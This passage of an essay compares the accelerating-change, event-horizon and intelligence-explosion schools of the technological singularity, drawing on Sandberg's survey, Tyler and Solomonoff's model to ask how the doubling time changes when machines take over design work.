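| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive. |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds that surpass human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction. | People cannot predict anything about that future. |
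| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence creates technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress moves from the speed of neurons to the speed of transistors. |

He argues that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose computing power doubles every year until 2030, when machines overtake the best chip designers. If it keeps doubling every year, the next ten doublings take until 2040. If the machines take over the design work, and each doubling after the first takes half as long as the one before, all ten are finished before 2032. Both forecasts fit every measurement up to 2030, but by 2035 the first predicts only five of those doublings and the second predicts all ten.

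Yudkowsky complains that people mash the three schools together into "Singularity paste". He is even more annoyed by people who read a blog post about a newspaper article on the singularity, miss all three ideas, and conclude that it is a religion for geeks.

Yudkowsky's strong claim about an intelligence explosion goes beyond what Good wrote, since Good did not say how fast it would happen. A self-improvement loop with small gains and long delays could follow a fairly smooth curve for years, so Good's argument does not rule out Kurzweil's forecast. The schools also overlap more than they appear to in the table. Kurzweil accepts the self-improvement loop, and Yudkowsky's own example of people using brain implants to design better implants closely resembles Kurzweil's scientists who rebuild their own minds.

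Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", placing Kurzweil under accelerating change and Good under intelligence explosion. Another meaning, the "inflexion point", is the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people expect. Sandberg warns that writers often combine things that may happen together but do not have to.

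One of his models produces an apparent explosion without Kurzweil's accelerating progress or Good's self-improving machines. In it, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If people hardly notice differences between machines far below their own level, they will see little progress for decades, and then machines will seem to shoot past them.

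Sandberg also explains why Kurzweil's charts are poor evidence for Good's intelligence explosion. Anyone who looks for the singularity in historical data has to assume it will come from a process already under way. If an intelligence explosion begins only when machines reach a certain ability, data from before that point is probably not evidence for or against it.

Even so, Sandberg opens by quoting von Neumann and Good together and finds a "unifying theme" of accelerating technology in both. In the quoted passage, Good mentions no acceleration before the first ultraintelligent machine. Sandberg also ends the Good quotation with a period just before the proviso that the machine be docile, as Kurzweil did.

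AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, says that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers no longer use the word much. It also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a hard takeoff, since machines could improve themselves slowly at first, and people could make a sudden leap without any self-improving machine.

### When joining the arguments is a thesis

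Some writers join the two arguments deliberately. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tim Tyler argues that Good was wrong to think the explosion requires an ultraintelligent machine. He says it requires only an intelligent system that can modify itself, and he thinks people and their machines already form one. As evidence, he says that no one could design a modern processor without computers, and that programs already find errors in code, reorganize it and translate it from languages that are easier for people to write. He regards this self-improvement as the latest part of a "technology explosion" that began with evolution.

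Tyler does not expect a sudden speed-up when people leave the loop. He argues that machines will already be writing most of the code by then, and that people will withdraw gradually by reviewing it less often. His prediction about machines writing code has held up well, now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

But progress can still accelerate sharply when people withdraw from the work gradually. Suppose the machines' part of the work takes almost no time, and the people's part falls by ten percentage points a year. When people still do 50 percent of the original work, progress is twice as fast as it was without machines. At 40 percent it is 2.5 times as fast, at 20 percent five times, and at 10 percent ten times. The same yearly drop therefore adds a quarter to the speed when it goes from 50 to 40 percent, but doubles the speed when it goes from 20 to 10.

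Tyler's own evidence for continuity also includes a large change of pace. He quotes Moravec's estimate that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 15 million years, whereas the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. Brain size and processing power are different measures, and there were many steps in between, but the doubling time fell roughly ten-millionfold. If the move from natural selection to human engineering made that much difference, a long history of acceleration is a weak reason to expect a smooth curve when machines replace the engineers.

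Versions of the continuity view remain popular. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. He could be right, as could Kurzweil and Tyler. The disagreement is about how much faster design becomes without people, and choosing a definition can't settle it.

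A model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, described in Sandberg's survey, explicitly joins the two ideas. In the model, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles at a steady rate as long as the number of computer scientists is constant, which is the kind of trend Kurzweil's argument relies on. Once AI systems can do the scientists' work, companies buy more of these systems each year, and the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the size of the whole research community. This feedback belongs to Good's kind of argument.

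Sandberg works through an example in which the doubling time starts at four years. If spending on AI initially adds as much research capacity each year as all human scientists provide, the formula reaches infinity in four to five years. If it adds only a hundredth as much, this takes about 21 years. The model leaves out the possibility that improvements get harder to find, but its assumptions are explicit, so a critic can dispute each one.

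It is a mistake to use evidence for one argument to support the other, or a flaw in one to dismiss the other, without saying how the two are connected. Some writers connect them with a claim about what will happen to the doubling time as machines take over the design work. Kurzweil says that it will keep to the old curve, Tyler that it will shrink without a sudden break, and Solomonoff that it will shrink in proportion to the number of researchers. *Time* presented Good's argument and Kurzweil's date without asking what would happen to the doubling time.
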